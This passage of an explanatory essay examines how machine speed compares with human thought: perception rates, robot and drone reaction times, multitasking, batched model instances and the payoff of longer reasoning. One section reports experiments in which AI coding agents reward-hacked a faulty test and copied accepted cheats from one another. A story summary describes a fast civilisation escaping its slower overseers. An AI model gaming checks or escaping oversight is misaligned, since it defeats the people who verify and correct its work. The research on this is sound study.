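His stronger argument is a challenge to explain what felt duration is. One theory is that an event feels long when a lot of thinking happens during it. But it seems wrong that a headache gets worse merely because the sufferer is thinking faster. Another theory, which goes back to von Baer, is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it fills more of them.

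Mogensen finds only one general reason why more frames might make a pain worse. If a mind is briefly unconscious between frames, packing the frames closer together could leave less time free of pain. The pain would then be worse because it filled more clock time, and this effect would have a limit. If each frame lasted 10 milliseconds and each gap lasted 30, closing the gaps would make the pain four times worse, and any further speedup would add nothing.

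Neither side has settled whether a faster mind would see events in slow motion. The Simone argument gives good reason to think that clock time is the wrong measure, but there is also good reason, from Mogensen, to doubt that anyone knows the right one.

Animals might offer some evidence, since their eyes work at very different rates. Schukraft examined whether flicker fusion could serve as a measure of how much time they experience. The argument in favour starts from the premise that fast vision takes extra energy, so it should evolve only in animals that can act on the extra detail. A ground squirrel that spots a predator has to judge whether it has been seen, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give. If it makes those decisions consciously, its conscious thought probably has to keep up with its eyes.

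One argument against slow-motion perception is that much quick behaviour needs no conscious thought. People pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel the pain, and a tsetse fly may do nearly everything by reflex. Another is that the flicker fusion rate falls in dim light, yet nobody feels time speed up on entering a dark room. A fly becomes harder to follow there, but its buzz keeps the same pitch.

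Schukraft estimated about a 40% chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks experienced time, even under ideal conditions. He thought it about 70% likely that species differ in their experience of time. Mogensen put the chance of morally important differences between 10% and 30%, because he doubts that differences in experienced time would matter morally.

### What the sensor misses

Suppose a mind with k = 10,000 watches the teacup through a camera that takes 60 pictures a second. The camera takes 27 pictures during a one-metre fall, and the mind waits 2 minutes and 47 seconds for each new one, so it sees a series of still pictures. Human eyes would be even worse. According to Mogensen, the light-sensitive cells in a human eye need 30 to 60 milliseconds to begin signalling the brain, which for this mind would be a delay of five to ten minutes.

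Extra thinking can fill some of the gaps. A falling cup obeys simple physics, so the mind could easily calculate where it was between two pictures. A fly is harder, because it may have turned and turned back in the meantime. For a movement that repeats, there is an exact rule:

pictures per second > 2 × repetitions per second

To track the wings of a hummingbird that beats them 50 times a second, a camera must take more than 100 pictures a second, and many more to show the shape of each beat. If it takes exactly 50 very short exposures a second, it catches the wings at the same point every time, and they look frozen. A faster mind would find no sign in those pictures that the wings had moved, however long it studied them.

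Faster cameras collect less light for each picture, which makes the pictures noisier. The camera would have to take 600,000 pictures a second for this mind to see the cup fall as smoothly as a person does at 60. Each exposure could then last at most 1.7 microseconds, a ten-thousandth of the longest exposure possible at 60 pictures a second. Light arrives as separate particles, called photons, and the number reaching a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of the average. If a pixel collects 10,000 photons in a sixtieth of a second, the random variation is about 100, or 1%. In 1.7 microseconds it collects about one photon, and the variation is about as large as the signal.

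Brighter lamps and bigger lenses help. Adding many pictures together also helps, but it gives up the speed. Animals face the same trade-off. In dim light, their eyes have to collect light for longer, which helps to explain why the nocturnal species in Healy and colleagues' data were so poor at seeing flicker.

Event cameras avoid part of the problem. Each pixel works independently and sends a signal when its brightness has changed by a certain amount, timed to within microseconds. The camera can therefore report a sudden movement without waiting for the next frame, and a still background produces almost no data. *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras* (Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza, 2020) describes a small drone that used such cameras to dodge objects thrown at it. The drone needed only 3.5 milliseconds to detect an object and decide how to avoid it. That seems instantaneous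 to a person, but it would be a 35-second wait for a mind with k = 10,000.

### How general models and robots watch the world

Today's general AI models use far fewer frames than an ordinary camera records. Google's Gemini models, for example, take one frame per second of video by default (tbreak, 2026). A cup could fall off a table and break between two consecutive frames, so the model would see it whole in one and in pieces in the next.

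The main reason for sampling so rarely is that frames quickly fill a model's context. In Gemini models of 2025, each frame took up 258 tokens, so 60 frames a second would have filled a context of a million tokens in just over a minute. Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* reports that its tests also used one frame a second, and that all but one of them used at most 256 frames per video. For an hour of film, that would be one frame every 14 seconds. Google advised users to slow down footage of fast action before uploading it, which gives the model more frames of the same event.

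In September 2026 Google added a mode in which Gemini selects which parts of a video to process and at what speed. Android Authority reports that the mode can pinpoint split-second changes while using up to 88% fewer tokens. The extra detail comes from frames already in the recording that the model used to skip. Since the mode works on uploaded files and YouTube videos, it helps the model study a fast event afterwards, but not react while the event is happening.

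A robot has to respond to events as they happen. A large model may need a tenth of a second or more to interpret a scene, but a robot's joints need corrections every few milliseconds. Many designers therefore combine a large, slow network with a small, fast one. In *Helix* (2025), the robot maker Figure describes a humanoid robot in which a model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene and instructions 7 to 9 times a second. A second network, with 80 million weights, uses the larger model's latest output and new camera images to adjust the robot's movements 200 times a second.

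Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a similar division between a large model in a data centre and a smaller program on the robot. The system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into movements. It sends several movements at a time, so the robot can still receive 50 commands a second. The movements look smooth, but some are based on camera images more than a quarter of a second old.

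Such a robot's reaction time therefore depends on what has happened. If a glass begins to slip, the fast network may be able to tighten the grip within a few hundredths of a second. If a child walks into the room and the robot ought to put the glass down, it has to wait for the slow model to detect the child and set a new goal.

### Drones against human pilots

People need roughly a fifth of a second to respond to something they see. James reports that Exner took 0.184 seconds on average to move his foot after seeing a spark. Assassin flies, which catch other insects in the air, have much smaller brains but need only 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare a response, according to Mogensen.

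Drone racing is a good test of how much this kind of speed helps, because people and machines can fly the same aircraft around the same course. Human pilots steer from the ground, wearing goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. Kaufmann and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built an autonomous drone called Swift and raced it against three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

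Swift's camera took 30 pictures a second, while the pilots' cameras took 120. But Swift responded to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels 1.1 metres in 40 milliseconds and 6.1 metres in 220. Swift also had sensors that measured its acceleration, which a pilot on the ground cannot feel. These sensors took readings far more often than the camera took pictures, so Swift could track its own movement in between.

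Swift lost ten races despite its quick reactions. It was slower than its opponent in two, and the other eight ended in collisions with a gate or the opponent. Kaufmann and colleagues had not trained it to recover from a crash, and a change in lighting could disrupt it. The human pilots could cope with both crashes and lighting changes.

In April 2025, an autonomous drone built by a team from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi, beating the other autonomous entries and then three human world champions in a knockout contest. *MonoRace* (2026), the team's account of the system, reports that the drone reached 100 kilometres an hour using a single camera and motion sensors. A small neural network on board sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, or about 110 times in the 220 milliseconds an expert pilot needs to react.

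These drones react much faster than humans but do hardly anything that resembles thought. They fly through gates of a known shape on a course they have prepared for, and they could not work out what to do if the rules changed. Systems that could are much slower to respond. Even at its lowest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra takes 3 seconds to start answering, 16 times as long as Exner took to move his foot. Gemini Robotics responds in 250 milliseconds, which is close to human speed.

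The machines that already act much faster than a human can react are specialised, such as racing drones and the fast controllers in robots. A general model can use them to act at that speed if it has chosen the goal in advance. A person may have several seconds to object while the model is choosing. Once a racing drone is flying, a person who sees it go wrong takes a fifth of a second to touch the controls, and in that time it flies another six metres.

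## Doing many things at once

A person flying a racing drone can do hardly anything else at the same time. A machine might fly the drone while answering letters and holding a few hundred telephone calls. Several minds of ordinary speed could do this work, although people often imagine a single fast one. Understanding why humans are so bad at combining tasks makes it easier to judge which of these abilities depend on speed.

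### Why people do one demanding thing at a time

Most people can walk and talk at once, but laboratory experiments show that even easy tasks can interfere with each other. For example, a volunteer might have to press one of two keys depending on the pitch of a tone, and name a letter when it appears on a screen. Each task takes less than a second, and they use different senses and muscles. Yet if the letter appears very soon after the tone, the volunteer takes longer to name it.

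Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews decades of experiments on it. The delay occurs with hand and eye movements, with voice and foot responses, and when a sound is followed by a light. Volunteers respond late even when they know exactly when the second signal will come, so surprise does not explain the delay. It nearly disappears when they are allowed to ignore the first signal.

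Pashler's explanation is a bottleneck in the middle of each task. The brain can perceive one signal while it deals with another, and it can carry out one movement while it prepares another, but it can choose only one response at a time. To take some invented figures, suppose that perceiving a signal takes 100 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200, and making the response takes 100. The choice for the second task has to wait until the first choice is finished, so for a given gap between the two signals:

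second reaction time = 400 + (200 − gap) milliseconds, if the gap is under 200

With a gap of 50 milliseconds, the second response takes 550 milliseconds instead of 400. Shortening the gap by a millisecond adds a millisecond to the delay, which is close to what many experiments find. A rival theory is that people divide their mental capacity between the tasks. This should slow both responses, but often the first one hardly changes.

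Musslick and Cohen, in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (2021), suggest that tasks interfere with each other because they share representations, the patterns of brain activity that stand for things like a colour or a word. They doubt that the brain has a single central device for choosing, since it does so much else in parallel.

Their main example uses coloured words. Someone who can already read aloud learns to point to whichever word appears. The quickest way to learn this is to reuse the representations the brain already has for reading. The person then has to point to the word and say the colour of its ink at the same time. One task goes from word to hand and the other from colour to mouth, but the representation of the word also has a route to the mouth, left over from reading, so the word interferes with naming the colour. Separate representations for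 pointing would prevent this but take longer to learn.

On this account, people do one thing at a time because their brains use the same parts for different tasks, and attending to a single task keeps the others from interfering. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, tested whether this sharing is worthwhile by working out when an ideal learner would choose shared representations over separate ones. Under a wide range of conditions, it chose shared ones, giving up the ability to multitask later so that it could learn faster at first.

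The effects of practice give some support to this view. People who practise two tasks together can reduce the delay and sometimes eliminate it, presumably because the brain gradually builds separate representations of the tasks. Defenders of the bottleneck theory reply that the brain merges the two tasks into one, but that does not easily explain why the improvement carries over to similar tasks they have not practised.

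### Ten bits a second

People also seem to be very slow even when they do one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In Twenty Questions, twenty good questions can pick out one thing from about a million, so a player who thinks of something in a few seconds has made a choice containing about 20 bits.

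Zheng and Meister's standard example is typing. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits a second. To test whether finger speed sets this limit, they looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One champion inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits a second. A record holder who memorised binary digits reached 4.9 bits a second. Estimates for speech and reading range from about 28 to 45 bits a second.

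The senses collect far more than this. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, more than 100 million times as much as the person acts on. They find that a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the gap. A realistic model of a simple decision needs only 2,000 neurons, and the front of the human brain has enough for thousands of such circuits. Even so, a chess grandmaster considers one line of play at a time, and a guest at a party follows one conversation. Zheng and Meister suggest that this may be a relic of the first brains, which steered animals towards food. An animal is in only one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it never needed to consider several routes at once.

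*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would make the rate vastly higher, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. The estimate also leaves out how much work goes into each choice, so a grandmaster's move might count as 5 bits whether it took a second or half an hour.

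For that reason, 10 bits a second is a poor basis for estimating the speed factor k. The same calculation converts GPT-6 Astra's 35 words a second to about 175 bits a second, but this only repeats the comparison of word rates in different units. The research on multitasking is more useful. If Musslick and Cohen are right, the limit on multitasking comes from how brains learn, so a machine that works differently may not have it, though a faithful simulation of a human brain would have it at any speed.

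### One fast mind taking turns

A simulated brain could still appear to do many things at once by switching between them quickly. A chess master who plays thirty opponents does this, walking from board to board while each opponent thinks. The number of conversations that a fast mind can keep up in this way is

N = k × g / (w + s)

where g is the clock time between one reply and the next in each conversation, w is the subjective time the mind spends on each reply, and s is the subjective time it loses in switching. Suppose that k is 1,000 and each caller expects a reply every 10 seconds. The mind has 10,000 seconds of subjective time to divide among its callers. If it spends 10 seconds on each reply and 2 on switching, it can hold about 830 conversations.

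The mind can think longer about each reply only if it holds fewer conversations. It can hold 161 conversations at once if it spends a minute of thought on each reply, but only two if it spends an hour.

Two seconds is probably too little time to switch between conversations. Nearly three hours of subjective time pass between one reply to a caller and the next, and the mind speaks to more than 800 other people in between. Anyone returning to a conversation after such a break would want to check their notes. If that takes 30 seconds, the number of conversations falls from 830 to 250. A higher k does not reduce the subjective time needed for each switch.

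Musslick and Cohen think that a brain cannot simply eliminate the delay in switching between tasks. Concentrating on a task means keeping its representations strongly active, and this activity lingers after the task ends. A brain that dropped these representations more easily could switch faster but would also be easier to distract.

The calculation also depends on messages arriving evenly. If all 830 callers spoke at the same moment, the last would wait the full 10 seconds for an answer.

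### Many instances of one model

Companies that run language models serve large numbers of users by running many instances of the same model, each with its own context, which holds the text of one conversation or task. This is how ChatGPT can talk to a great many people at once.

The instances often share a chip through a method called batching. Fetching the weights from memory takes much of the time, so the chip fetches each layer's weights once and applies them to many contexts before moving on to the next layer. One pass through the model adds one token to every conversation in the batch.

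The conversations do not mix, because each occupies its own row in the grid of numbers that the chip multiplies, and the model processes each one using only earlier text from the same context. If a user tells one instance a secret, the others do not receive it, even if they are running on the same chip at the same moment. Instances can learn from one another only if someone gives them a way to, such as a shared file or a program that passes messages between them.

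When people multitask, their tasks interfere with each other because they can't copy their brain to handle a second task. Like a brain, a model reuses its internal representations for many tasks, but running it as separate instances avoids this interference because each instance applies those representations to its own context.

### One mind or many

If language models had minds, batching would make them hard to count. A single multiplication on the chip may advance a hundred conversations, and successive replies in one conversation may come from different machines. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) considers a model whose computations would produce consciousness if they ran alone. It isn't clear what happens to that consciousness when a cluster of chips interweaves those computations with the ones for other chats. Shiller looks for help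 in philosophers' debates about personal identity.

The philosopher David Chalmers has asked what people are talking to when they use a chatbot. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a critical essay, lists the candidates he considers: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance spread over several machines, and a thread, which links the successive pieces of computation in one conversation. Chalmers prefers the thread. According to the Simons Foundation's notice for his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he thinks users deal with virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls them quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have real minds.

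Chalmers compares this to an online shopping cart. Computers in several places may store and display the cart, but the customer still has one cart with the same contents. In Bay Area Science's notice for his May 2026 talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he also promises parallels with *Severance*, a television series about office workers who cannot remember their home lives at work or their work at home. Similarly, two conversations with the same model share a character and general knowledge, but neither has the other's memories.

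The critical essay considers the search for a physical location a dead end. That may well be true for predicting what a system will do, where it is enough to know that instances have the same weights, so they tend to respond alike to the same text, but different contexts, so they know different things. The number of minds matters much more in ethics. If each thread could suffer, a company that opened a million conversations would have a million beings to consider, rather than the one it would have if the model were the only mind.

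### Trading speed for numbers

A company with a fixed number of chips can run more instances or faster ones, and batching determines the trade-off. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a chip needs 20 milliseconds to fetch all the weights, and each conversation in the batch adds 0.1 milliseconds of work. Generating one token then takes 20 + 0.1 × B milliseconds, where B is the number of conversations.

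| Conversations in the batch | Time per token | Tokens a second for each | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1 ms | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 30 ms | 33 | 3,300 |
| 1,000 | 120 ms | 8 | 8,300 |

When a chip goes from handling one conversation to 100, each user's speed falls by a third, but the chip does 67 times as much work, so hardly anyone would pay for a chip to themselves. Going from 100 to 1,000 is a harder choice, because each token becomes 60% cheaper but users get their tokens at a quarter of the speed. A company that charges more for a fast mode may just be running smaller batches.

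In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of simulated human brains, or ems, that pay for their own computing. He expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, so an hour of subjective time would cost about the same at any speed in that range. Ems could choose a speed to suit the job, and managers would often run faster than the workers they supervise. An em with too much to do could also make copies of itself that would each finish one task and then stop. Language models on today's chips cost more per token when they run faster. In the table, a token in the batch of 100 costs two and a half times as much as one in the batch of 1,000.

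*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, offers guesses about how many copies of a model a fictional leading company might run and how fast they might work. At one stage, the company runs 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Later it runs 300,000 copies of a better model at about 50 times human speed, so the copies get through a year of work every week.

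Multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the total amount of thinking, which in the later stage equals that of 15 million people. Fifteen million copies at human speed could produce the same total, and they would work equally well for answering customers' questions. They would be slower on a project in which every step depends on the one before. If such a project needs 50 weeks of thought at human speed, a copy running 50 times faster finishes it in a week, while human-speed copies take 50 weeks however many there are.

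### When dividing the work helps

Few jobs are as simple as either of those. In *Superintelligence 5*, ten people searching the internet for a fact gain little over one, though according to the notes this depends on how much the searchers' times vary. If finding the fact is mostly luck, like drawing tickets until one wins, ten searchers will find it about ten times sooner on average. If they would all try the same sites in the same order, nine of them add nothing. Ten instances of one model are probably closer to the second case, unless someone gives each a different place to look.

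Organisations are also slower than the people in them, according to the notes. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can try to stop the thief at once, but the company contributes only the thinking it did months or years earlier, when it wrote its procedures.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, the agents debated with one another, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team changed the success rate.

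| Task | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computer work | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis divides well because different agents can read different material at the same time. A lone agent tended to read sources one at a time and run out of effort before it had covered enough. The Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each action depends on the previous one. To make a certain kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the third agent had useful work, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already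 see the inventory.

Teams also tended to help less as the single agent got better. Once one agent could solve more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding more agents usually lowered the success rate. The best models in the comparison, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old, and today's models would exceed 45% on many more tasks. This suggests that teams would now help less on the tasks Kim and colleagues used, though people may now give teams harder tasks.

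Giving teams and single agents equal computing budgets makes the comparison fair but limits what it shows. Each member of a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone, whereas a company that wants a result quickly may pay for ten agents with full budgets. Kim and colleagues also measured success rather than finishing time. A team that does slightly worse than one agent could still be worth using if it finishes in an hour instead of a day.

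Checking helped within the teams. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiplied by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked separately, and by 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These factors measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that teams got wrong was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

### Copies that cheat together

People often rely on a second opinion because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. A second copy of the same model is a weaker check, since whatever misleads one copy may mislead the others. Copies can also pick up bad habits from one another.

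*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could submit honest code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code that passed the faulty test.

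Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put copies of the same model into teams with a shared record, which showed each agent's code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated, though the record was still empty and no agent had seen another's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which pushed many copies toward cheating by telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

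Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If three agents each cheated 7% of the time independently, all three would cheat about once in 2,900 attempts. If the first still cheated 7% of the time but the second and third each followed an accepted cheat 94% of the time, all three would cheat about once in 16 attempts.

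Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Evidently, they had learned a method that passed the test and used it despite the rejection.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and none of the code was labelled. One agent in each network always cheated. Over three more rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

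The habit lasted longer in some settings than in others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, each agent stayed in the same conversation and got a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh instance took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The weights never changed, so most of the habit must have been in the context.

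Several OpenAI models and two open models copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Vaid warns that such rankings may depend on the setting, because another group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI rival. The results show that an agent's behavior when it works alone doesn't always predict its behavior among copies of itself. They don't show how often agents copy cheats in ordinary use, because all the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

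## What extra thinking time buys

A mind with k = 10,000 can think about a problem for 27 years between one morning and the next. How much good this does depends on why the problem is hard. If it is hard only because it takes a lot of work, speed is what the mind needs. But the mind may also lack the ability or the facts to solve it, and it is much less clear that extra time can make up for either.

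### One picture every ten years

The best-known argument for the power of thinking time is *That Alien Message*, a short story Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as able as Einstein are common. One day, stars all over the sky begin to brighten or dim, one per second, in a pattern that astronomers read as binary digits. After a month and a half they have 4.2 million digits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 points. Then the stars stop changing for ten years.

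Scientists spend the ten years developing theories, and two survive. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as the output of a simple computer program. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 digits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, so physicists revise their equations. By the fifth, which looks almost exactly as they expected, they have worked out much of the physics of another universe from a handful of still pictures.

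The senders turn out to be slow and not very clever, and people conclude that their own universe is a simulation on the senders' computer. They study the senders, plan how to escape their control, and succeed before the senders suspect anything. Between the start of the conversation and the escape, half a billion years pass for the civilisation and three days for the senders.

Those figures imply a k of about 60 billion, at which the ten years between pictures would be about 5 milliseconds for the senders. This is far beyond what the hardware estimates support. At k = 10,000, three days would give the civilisation 82 years. In the story, it also has a huge population of people who are cleverer than the senders. It therefore has all three of Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence, so we can't tell from its success what speed alone would achieve.

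Yudkowsky's main argument is that data could reveal far more than human scientists ever learn from it. On average, a new binary digit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so n digits can single out at most one possibility in 2<sup>n</sup>. Twenty digits could pick one theory from a million, and a single grid has 4.2 million digits. He says this holds even though much of a picture is redundant. He writes that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's.

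### What a falling apple leaves out

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal accepts that the first few pictures would be very informative. If the apple turns slightly, its shifting markings suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. A third picture can show that the apple is speeding up. After that, each new frame adds less, and someone who has seen twenty frames of steady acceleration learns almost nothing from the twenty-first.

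Many theories would fit those frames. The apple would fall in the same way if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground pulled on everything. Newton's theory looks worse than these because it needs an enormous mass somewhere outside the frame. It also implies that two apples falling side by side attract each other, which they don't visibly do. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction would move each one about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than this attraction. (titotal's figure for the movement is a tenth of the one given here, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.)

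Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 18th century, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air. Collecting such data takes a deliberate experiment. Choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity takes even finer measurements, such as that of a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit. titotal also gave readers pictures of an apple and some grass to study, and later revealed that both were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither theory.

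Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would have general relativity among its hypotheses, and mathematicians can prepare theories in advance, as Riemann did with the geometry Einstein later used. Yudkowsky also accepts that a digit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. titotal argues, in effect, that a webcam video of an apple is almost uncorrelated with whatever distinguishes the rival theories. A fast mind could write down the right theory along with a great many wrong ones, but it couldn't work out which was right just by thinking longer.

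But Yudkowsky makes a good case that people leave a lot of the information in their existing data unused. An AI that has read the scientific literature starts with centuries of measurements, and titotal agrees that a real AI would be far less constrained than one with two pictures. Even in the story, people learn some of the senders' physics from papers the senders wrote.

### A dog's mind at high speed

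Lack of ability may be harder to overcome than lack of data. In a 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. His point was that it would still be a dog's mind. If he is right, there is reason to think that speed can't replace quality superintelligence.

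The example is convincing partly because a dog can't write anything down. A person who can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head can do it on paper by taking small steps and recording each result. Language models can also write out their reasoning and build on it, so researchers can measure how much extra reasoning helps.

### More steps or more attempts

A model can spend extra time on one long line of reasoning, which developers train it to produce and users can often lengthen by choosing a higher effort setting. Alternatively, several instances can attempt the problem separately, and someone can pick the best answer. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, then

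chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. But no number of attempts will help if the chance is zero, as it is for the dog. Extra attempts are also useless if nobody can recognise the right answer among them.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 leading models on five main sets of tasks, allowing 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the standard budgets. Scores kept rising well past the standard budgets on very hard mathematics, command-line work and expert exam questions, but rose less on some other tasks. Making several separate attempts helped most with exam and medical questions, and least when the model had to work step by step in a computer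 environment.

Newer models usually gained more from the largest budgets, because they could solve harder problems and solve them more reliably. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* describes a similar pattern, in which the returns to extra computing eventually level off, but a more capable AI gets further before they do.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, warns that charts of such gains can be highly misleading because the computing axis usually goes up in multiples. A straight line on such a chart means that every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. If the first tenfold increase raises a score from 40 to 50, reaching 60 takes 100 times the original amount of thinking, and reaching 80 takes 10,000 times. On this curve, a speed factor of 10,000 adds only 40 points, and real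 curves may flatten sooner. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis of benchmark scores by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens.

More thinking may still be a good substitute for more training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites Ord's estimate that 100 times more thinking improves a model about as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful answers. Epoch AI considers the data behind this estimate thin. It adds that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast, so a job that needs a lot of thinking today may soon need much less.

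### When longer reasoning goes wrong

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested models from that year on questions designed to make them less accurate when they reasoned for longer. In one, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added some irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits it had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1 got about 70% right in its shortest attempts and 30% in its longest. Models tended to try to use everything in the question. OpenAI's o3 was less affected, and longer reasoning did not lower accuracy in this way on ordinary arithmetic tests.

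Scores also tend to be lower on ordinary mathematics problems when the reasoning is very long. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted models' answers into ten groups by reasoning length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93% of the time in its best group, which was of medium length, but only 44% in the longest. A newer kind of model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, still scored 84% in its longest group, a few points below its best.

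DeepSeek-R1's longer attempts may have been less accurate because it finished easier problems sooner, so their lower accuracy doesn't show that long reasoning ruined its answers. Students still writing at the end of an exam may likewise do worse than those who left early, because many who found it easy have gone. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) separated this effect from real harm by asking small open models for an answer at regular intervals as they worked on mathematics problems. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy among unfinished attempts fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The attempts still running had improved by 8.5 points, but the loss of successful attempts as they finished lowered the average by 16.8 points.

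Zhou and colleagues also looked at 379 points where this model already had the right answer. When it continued reasoning, its accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, mostly because of a few problems. At 90 of these points, they inserted a false claim that the model had made a mistake and that a wrong answer was correct. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it usually recovered from the error and was right 94% of the time, almost as often as without the false claim.

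Extra thinking seems to be wasted more often than it is harmful. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that, in six open models, an average of 64% of thinking tokens came after the answer had reached its highest accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes small models that learned to reason for longer when researchers rewarded length, but increasingly repeated the same reasoning.

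### Choosing experiments

Scientists can learn more from fewer observations by working out which experiment would be most informative. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or building a model of human preferences. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours and last up to 120 hours in total, with no limit on how much the model could think in that time.

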